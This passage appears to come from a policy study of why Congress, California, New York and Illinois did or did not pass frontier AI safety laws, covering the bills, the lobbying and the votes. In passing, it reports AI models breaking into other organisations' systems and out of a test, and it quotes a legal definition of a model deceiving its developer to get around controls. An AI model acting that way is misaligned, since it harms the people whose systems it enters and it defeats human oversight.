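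State legislatures offer a better test, because many of their members had sponsored AI bills before Leading the Future appeared in August 2025. Researchers could compare sponsors who were planning to run for Congress, and so were possible targets, with similar sponsors who were not. If the threat of being targeted works, the first group should have become less willing than the second to introduce another frontier AI bill, and the difference should have grown after the campaign against Bores. Researchers would also have to account for Public First's promise of help, which gives sponsors who plan to run for Congress a reason to introduce one.

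## Case history: the United States Congress, 2023 to 2026

All this money went towards influencing a Congress that had passed no statute on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Its members had heard warnings for more than three years. The Senate majority leader had helped draft one of the bills, as had the chair of the committee responsible for it.

| Stage | Congress |
|---|---|
| First official statement | July 2023 at the latest, when Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed superhuman AI at a public hearing |
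| First bill text | December 2024, from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues of both parties |
| First recorded vote | None on the floor of either chamber |
| Enactment | None |
| Entry into force | None |

Members had earlier introduced bills on single dangers, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but Romney's bill was apparently the first to cover the catastrophic risks of frontier models in general. He introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, too late for it to pass. Romney, a Utah Republican, had announced his retirement in 2023, which fits the prediction that members speak more freely about the risk once they are leaving. But his co-sponsors were staying, so fear of voters and donors had not stopped them from backing the bill.

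### Closed forums and unfinished bills, 2023–24

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and other guests briefed senators in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two advocates for AI regulation, recall writing to Schumer that June to object. The Senate never released a full record, and the report that followed emphasised new funding and said little about guardrails. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy helped stop legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need for them.

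Schattschneider would have agreed that a small audience favours the stronger side. But a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held public hearings on AI in the same period, and those produced no law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. They could stop a bill that way because most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and the Democrats had 51.

Schumer chose to raise the subject, so his conduct does not look like strategic avoidance. Blocked action fits better, although the forums also gave senators something to point to that offended nobody, as the study does in the model of a legislator's choice. Hickok and Rotenberg list other bipartisan AI bills that failed in those years, on deceptive election material, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data. Most of these did not concern catastrophic risk. Whatever stopped them could also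 have stopped a frontier safety law, even if no senator was afraid of the subject.

Two pairs of senators had started work on broader rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for licensing the developers of advanced models. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got a bill on AI accountability through committee in 2024, but it never reached the floor.

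In the House, the leaders of both parties set up a task force, which delivered its findings on 17 December 2024 (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024), 17 days before that Congress ended. The task force resembles Weaver's temporary commissions, but it could also fairly count as a remedy for inattention, because members new to a technical subject have good reason to study it first.

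### The attempt to ban state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea in the Senate. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

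The margin probably exaggerates the opposition. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it on the record. By the autumn they were trying again. Cruz told Fox News that "it is the White House that is driving". House Republican leaders backed an attempt to put the ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. But Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*.

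Congress enacted the defence bill in December without the ban. Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the bill's AI safeguards as very limited. One requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI systems perform.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, called it an attempt to "kill responsible safety reforms passed by states" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order*, 2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and states kept passing AI laws in 2026.

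### Whether preemption without a federal standard is agenda denial

The 2025 ban would have left Congress as the only American legislature able to pass an enforceable frontier safety law, and Congress had not passed one. Baumgartner and Jones describe how critics who lose in one institution take their case to another. The ban would have closed all 50 state legislatures to those critics for a period spanning five House elections. State legislators could still have given speeches about catastrophic risk, but they would have had little reason to draft bills that nobody could enforce. Many state capitals would have had what Bachrach and Baratz call non-decisions.

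However, the ban was proposed openly and lost in a recorded vote. Its supporters also argued that because developers offer the same model in every state, 50 sets of rules could cost them a lot without making anyone safer. That argument doesn't depend on hiding a risk, and someone who accepts it can still want strict federal rules.

The federal duties that supporters would accept in exchange for preemption are better evidence of their aims. Preempting state AI laws is the main thing Congress can offer developers in return for such duties, so giving it away would leave developers with less reason to bargain. Anyone who wanted a single national standard should have tied the ban on state laws to one, but the 2025 version contained none. The ban would therefore have resulted in agenda denial, whatever its supporters intended. Sincere disagreement still best explains Cruz's support, because he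 had long argued in public that AI developers needed freedom to compete with China.

### Five bills in 2026

Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that members of both parties introduced more safety proposals after the 99–1 vote. By September 2026, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Five proposals dealt most directly with frontier models.

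| Sponsors | Main terms | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Text public since 4 June |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing leaders for a vote |
| Thune and Klobuchar, with Cruz (Senate) | Developers owe a duty of care; the government can block unsafe models; federal law overrides state laws | No text published |
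| Lieu and Moran (House) | Powerful models must have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| Sanders and Casar (Senate and House) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development | Announced that month |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of these. Their 269-page draft applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines would equal 73% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, but less than 1% for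 a company with $50 billion in revenue.

The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but the loudest objections came from people who wanted a stronger law. *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), a statement from the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected the draft the day it appeared. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Another safety advocate, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preempting state laws.

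In the model, the pressure against backing a safety law comes from its opponents. Trahan also faced pressure from people who agreed with her about the danger. Sincere disagreement about the remedy explains this bill's trouble better than avoidance of the issue does.

The Senate bill had the most powerful authors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that government experts take part.

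Senators had come close to a deal in July. Disagreements with Anthropic then held it up, according to Newsquawk's (2026) summary of Punchbowl News' reporting. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions against companies. The summary does not explain why senators needed the company's agreement.

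Cruz had hoped to hold a committee session on AI bills on 29 July. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that he would probably need the administration's approval to confidently bring forward a package that also covered child safety and copyright. He cancelled a session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

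If IAPP was right, the President could stop a bill without vetoing it, because a chair who expected the President's opposition would not schedule it. There would then be no vote or veto on record, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a non-decision. But Cruz also had an ordinary reason to wait, because Republicans held 53 Senate seats and a bill without Democratic support could pass his committee and still fail on the floor.

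Blocked action best explains why the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills had not received a vote. Their sponsors had published the proposals but did not control the legislative calendar. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote.

Sanders and Casar asked for much more. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and noted that the full text was not yet out when he announced it. The proposal fits Mayhew's concept of position-taking, though Sanders may also sincerely believe in it. Sincere disagreement is enough to explain why most of his colleagues did not support a pause.

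More modest measures attracted less attention. In June the House Science Committee approved a measure to improve the government's ability to test frontier systems, according to the office of Rep. Foushee (2026), a North Carolina Democrat. In August George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed monitoring how well AI systems can do AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

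### The request for hearings

On 10 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked him to schedule open hearings immediately, at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would describe the dangers. They wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine" and that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. They also mentioned job losses.

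The signers had no power to call the hearings themselves, so blocked action fits their case. It is harder to explain why other members did not sign. Only nineteen did, about 4% of the House, though signing takes almost no effort. Some members may never have seen the letter. Others may have disliked its tone or its sponsors, who include Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

The letter was a public warning to Johnson of the kind the model describes. On 15 September he announced that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. The members had asked for sworn public testimony, which would have let more people judge the companies' answers than a White House meeting would. Johnson also said that the industry's warnings about the end of humanity were overstated, as a Speaker who sincerely disagreed with them would. Such a Speaker might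 see the hearings as theatre, but one who feared what witnesses would say before an election could have acted in the same way.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September made the subject hard to ignore. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people familiar with the Senate talks considered the Thune–Klobuchar bill the only one with a chance before 2027. On 14 September Schumer, by then the minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on model testing, technology transfers to China and cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Leaders' public positions that month differed more than their shared failure to act would suggest. Most of the following remarks come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting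 guardrails* (2026).

| Date | Politician | Position | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Trump | The danger is a "hoax", and the government already has great power over the companies | Sincere disagreement |
| 15 September | Johnson | Companies can regulate themselves, and a moratorium would help China | Sincere disagreement |
| 15 September | Thune | He is working on a bill but does not know if it will get "any traction" | Strategic avoidance or disagreement over terms |
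| 15 September | John Barrasso, the Republican whip | He does not see a vote coming, because time is short and other bills have priority | Inattention, in the sense of lack of time |
| 15 September | Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee | Federal standards must be strong, with independent testing | Sincere disagreement about the remedy |
| 29 September | Cruz | The committee cannot act before the election without agreement between the parties | Blocked action |

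Thune's motives are the hardest to judge. As majority leader, he decides what reaches the floor, so whether a bill gets traction depends partly on him. But he was also helping to write this one, and he would have had easier ways to bury the subject if he had wanted to. He may have wanted the law but not a public quarrel with Trump seven weeks before an election. No private remark confirming this has become public.

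Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch the same day, and several told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth. Warnings about AI were leading the news, so ignorance cannot explain this. Hawley wanted a vote on his bill and the President was calling the danger a hoax, so a long discussion could have divided the party. The lunch is still only weak evidence of avoidance, because senators may have spent the hour on the other bills that Barrasso mentioned.

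Tillis, who was retiring, openly disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax". He still wanted regulation to begin with the industry, which could set its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. His retirement may have made him more willing to contradict the President, but his preference for light rules seems genuine, since in 2025 he had cast the only vote to keep the proposed ban on state AI laws.

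The documents contain one direct example of strategic reasoning. A member of the staff of Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had built an AI program that analysed colleagues' posts on X. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in a September memo the program advised Jeffries to pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and to avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he did not know about the program and had never used its output. Contrary to part of the advice, he told ABC that Congress needed to "begin to act urgently". The memo shows that even software could easily produce the argument for avoidance, but not that any politician followed it.

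### The opponents' reasons

Johnson's main argument was that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, since a pause that bound only American companies could let others catch up. The argument is weaker against the other four bills, none of which would stop all development. Testing could still delay some releases, and the government could use its power under the Thune–Klobuchar bill to block a model indefinitely.

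Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. This is partly true. Hacking is a crime, and Hawley acknowledged that the administration was already doing some informal testing. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a developer whose model escapes unexpectedly may not have intended any intrusion. Officials or companies can also stop informal testing whenever they want, which is why Hawley proposed to "put a little more process around it".

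The third reason was doubt about the danger. In six posts on 14 September, Trump compared fear of AI with what he called the hoaxes of global warming and Russian interference, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reported. He asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Wilson's theory suggests that large companies sometimes gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. Some of their leaders may also fear AI. Only a day before the posts, Trump had appeared to move towards the popular side by saying that some regulation was necessary.

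By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee session would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Also on 29 September, the White House announced its voluntary accord with the industry, which Jeffries later called "entirely unenforceable". The accord was also an easier option than a law for senators who wanted to show that Washington had responded.

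### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain control, including the power to compel testimony, on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised. In the NBC News exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. When Pew asked voters in July which issues mattered to them, fewer than 4% named AI. The exit poll asked about AI directly and combined it with data centres, so it does not show that most of them voted on catastrophic risk, but it still gives members more reason to expect credit for acting.

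Two senators are competing to lead the new Senate majority, and both have made promises about AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, proposes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the harm they cause. He would also ban AI systems from developing their own successors (recursive self-improvement) where this could let them escape human control. His plan would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on scientific questions (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Schumer's spokesman promised "comprehensive legislation" and said work on it had been under way for months. By one count in late November, 16 Democratic senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen and most of the others were undecided.

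Van Hollen was replying to John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had asked both men on 19 November for a "day-one plan". Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold up to 56 seats and had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

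AI falls under every standing committee, and none is clearly responsible for its gravest risks. A new committee could solve this problem, which Debnam's distinction points to, but it could also become another study that delays a law. Much depends on whether it can write bills. The atomic energy committee could, unusually for a joint committee, while Hickenlooper describes his committee as a complement to the existing ones. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next leader to do the work in public this time.

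The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a party still debating how to proceed. With 56 Senate votes, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. But Democratic leaders will control the calendar from January, so if they hold no hearings and bring no frontier bill to the floor, they will no longer be able to say that Republican leaders stopped them.

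## Case history: California, New York and Illinois

While Congress was still negotiating, three state legislatures passed frontier safety laws that bind many of the companies a federal law would cover. Fear of developers or of blame is therefore not enough to keep catastrophic risk off every agenda. But unlike in Congress, Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and none of the states has the Senate's rule that most bills need 60 votes out of 100.

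| Stage | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official statement of the risk in the state | February 2024 at the latest | February 2024 at the latest | March 2025 at the latest | June 2025 at the latest |
| First bill text | February 2024 | January 2025, with publication duties added in July | March 2025 | February 2026, as SB 3312 |
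| First recorded floor vote | May 2024 | By early June 2025 | June 2025 | 21 May 2026 |
| Enactment | None (vetoed 29 September 2024) | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

In Congress, 17 months passed between Senator Blumenthal's public remarks on superhuman AI and the first general bill on frontier risks. State sponsors seem to have named the danger and proposed a remedy at about the same time. They also did not wait for a disaster, as all three laws predate the best-known incidents of 2026. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

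### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that developers would have had to run safety tests. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

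The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, an unofficial site about the legislation. Opposition grew as companies lobbied against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). Several prominent California Democrats in Congress also voiced concerns, The Hill reported. The main groups campaigning for the bill were Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

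A veto is easy to trace because one named person stops a bill on a known date, so a governor has more reason to put his concern about the danger on record than a committee chair who never schedules a hearing. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Neither inattention nor a belief that the risk was trivial explains his veto.

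He objected to how the bill addressed the risk. He said it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

The first two objections apply almost as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. That law also covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, regardless of where a company uses them. He may have thought that a disclosure law would mislead the public less because people would expect less from it. But these objections cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

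### From SB 1047 to SB 53

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must run safety tests | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No such duty |
| Liability | Attorney general can act over harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services |

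SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

Anthropic moved from cautious support for SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark praised the new bill for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still criticised the bill, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had campaigned for SB 1047, also worked for SB 53, although it gave them much less than the earlier bill would have.

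In its announcement, the California Governor's Office presented the law as proof that the state could protect the public while its AI industry thrived. Newsom called it "first-in-the-nation", and his office blamed the federal government for failing to act. Wiener thanked the governor for his leadership. Both men could claim credit for a law whose benefits nobody could yet see, which is not what one would expect from Mayhew's account of credit claiming.

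### The expert report: learning or delay

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders to advise on guardrails for AI. They were Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised the bill. Their group published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

The request looked like a substitute for action, meant to avoid blame. It offended nobody, and it gave Newsom something to point to if an AI disaster happened in the meantime. He also did not say which findings would lead him to sign a bill, which he could have done if he had only been waiting for information.

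The report itself caused little delay. The legislature had finished its regular session by the time of the veto, so a replacement bill would almost certainly have had to wait until 2025 anyway. The draft appeared in time for lawmakers to use it. Three weeks after the final version came out, Wiener added publication requirements to SB 53, which until then had mainly concerned whistleblowers and public computing.

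Some of the group's conclusions also weakened the case for inaction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence includes modelling and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. It said that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. It also found that the evidence on dangerous capabilities had grown since the veto, and even since the group's March draft. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

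The request was probably meant both to gather advice and to limit the political damage from the veto. Bommasani and colleagues recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent checks on developers' safety claims. SB 53 includes the first three but does not require an independent audit, which developers would probably have found more intrusive. This omission suggests that political risk still mattered.

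### New York's amendments

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

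| Provision | Text passed in June 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Employees who report dangers | Specific protection from retaliation | Section removed |
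| Large developers covered | Defined by spending on computing power | Defined by annual revenue above $500 million |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Regulator | Homeland security and emergency division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, able to write rules |

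A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, compared with 2% under the text the legislature passed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that the switch to a revenue threshold also leaves out developers that have raised billions from investors but sell little, and some Chinese companies.

The sponsors did win some things back. Hochul's first offer copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and the sponsors got the deadline changed back to 72 hours. The new office's power to write rules goes beyond anything in SB 53, so New York could tighten some duties later without another vote.

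Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had argued for matching state laws so that companies would know what to expect. Uniform rules reduce paperwork, but demanding them favours whichever law came first, and legislators had already weakened California's after pressure from developers. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had also set up a group, Leading the Future, that ran advertisements in New York. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* reported that the group named Bores as its first target while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature.

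Hochul still claimed credit for the law, writing on X that she, unlike Washington, cared about protecting people from AI's harms, Route Fifty reported. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported it, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The procedure also spread responsibility. Legislators could point to their vote for a ban on releasing unsafe models, and the governor could say she had signed a safety law. In January 2026 the Senate voted 58 to 1 for the amendments that removed the ban, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. That vote was on the record, but few voters are likely to have followed a bill amending a law the governor had already signed.

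### Illinois

Illinois legislators began 2026 with two opposite proposals. One of them, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if their AI had helped someone create a biological or nuclear weapon. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. A month later, OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

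By then both companies had endorsed SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws and adds an annual independent audit. Senators had held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills. They had also negotiated privately with the companies, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Senator Mary Edly-Allen gave up a stricter bill, which also covered chatbots used by children, after "red lines" emerged in the talks. Anthropic had supported the House version of that bill.

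The technology industry was divided over the bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Chamber of Progress wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The bill still passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president had not acted because many of them were "captive to special interests". Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, argued that the dangers were already real, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Harms like these may have made the law easier to justify, although both were far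 smaller than the catastrophes it defines.

Developers accepted an audit in Illinois a few months after New York had dropped its own, so they may not have found audits intolerable. They may have agreed because they already had to publish safety plans elsewhere, or in exchange for the end of the stricter bill. The audit only checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. As a next step, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release.

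The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds. Three involve injury, death or other actual harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's July breakout might fit none of them if nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive the company, so the law may have the gap one would expect from the asbestos rules.

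### Why some states legislate on AI

Few state AI laws resemble these three. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, analysed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33, or 12%, placed specific duties on those who develop or use AI, while 82 dealt with deepfakes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were apparently the only two about catastrophic risk from frontier models, less than 1% of the total. Statistical studies of state AI legislation therefore mostly explain other kinds of law.

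The Brookings study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. It scored each state on the age of its population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how its people vote. It then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome instead of estimating the separate effect of each condition.

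States with many AI bills tended either to lean Democratic and have younger populations, or to have high incomes and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fitted both descriptions. The researchers identified two barriers from these patterns. Some states lack the money and staff to write and enforce AI rules, while others have the capacity but are ideologically opposed to regulation. The ideological barrier is consistent with the survey of state legislators, in which Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to favour formal regulation.

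The study counts introduced bills, which legislators can use to take a position without passing anything. It does not measure lobbying or campaign spending, so it cannot distinguish legislators who dislike regulation from those who fear its opponents. It also classifies at least one state inconsistently, placing Virginia among states with Democratic governors in one analysis and among those with Republican governors in another.

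Preliminary research in the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* covers 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. Texas, Maryland and Georgia enacted the most. California was among the states that introduced the most bills but was not in the top ten for enacting them.

The UC Davis researchers also found that a state was more likely to enact AI laws if its neighbours had. States may imitate their neighbours, or neighbouring states may have similar politics and problems. Frontier safety laws spread differently, since California, New York and Illinois do not border one another. Their legislators copied text across the country, and lobbyists urged them to keep the laws similar.

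The median AI bill that became law took ten months, according to the same research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine. SB 315 took 17 months counting from January 2025, when a technical bill on predatory loans was filed under that number (Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). It took five months counting from the first bill with the same title, SB 3312, in February 2026, and less than eight weeks from the announcement of the negotiated text on 13 May. The short final stretch fits Kingdon's view that a ready-made proposal lets legislators move quickly.

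### Credit, cost and timing

State politicians evidently expected some credit for frontier safety laws. Wiener and Bores both entered races for Congress in October 2025, and Pritzker is a possible presidential candidate, so all three had reason to want a national reputation. But part of the credit probably came from opposing President Trump. Hochul and Pritzker both contrasted their action with Washington's neglect, an argument that wins a Democratic governor votes even from people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. A Republican governor would gain much less from that argument and would risk the White House pressure that Doug Fiefia faced in Utah.

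Reducing the duties on developers made a law politically easier to enact. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's testing and liability rules, so the governor could sign it without fighting most of the industry. New York then removed the ban on unsafe releases and most of the fines from its own bill. But SB 1047, the strongest bill, had also passed both chambers, and it failed only when the governor had to take sole responsibility for it. Legislators take less political risk in voting for a strict bill if they expect the governor to weaken or veto it.

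Acting later also helped. By 2026 the largest developers were already following California's rules, so a similar law required little more of them, and Illinois could add an audit without losing the support of OpenAI or Anthropic. This pattern offers some hope to people who accept weak laws as a first step, but it is based on only three states, and a federal law that overrides state rules could end it before another state acts.

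New York's law and the main duties in Illinois begin after the November 2026 elections for governor in both states. In the simple model, a late start like this makes a law less politically damaging. Regulators also needed time to set up new offices and reporting systems. California's law took effect only three months after it was signed, but Newsom could not run for governor again.

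## Case history: the European Union

The European Union had agreed on rules for frontier models by December 2023, almost two years before California enacted SB 53. No AI disaster had forced it to act, and the governments of its three largest economies had tried to stop the rules. Like the state laws, the AI Act is therefore hard to explain with the theory of strategic avoidance.

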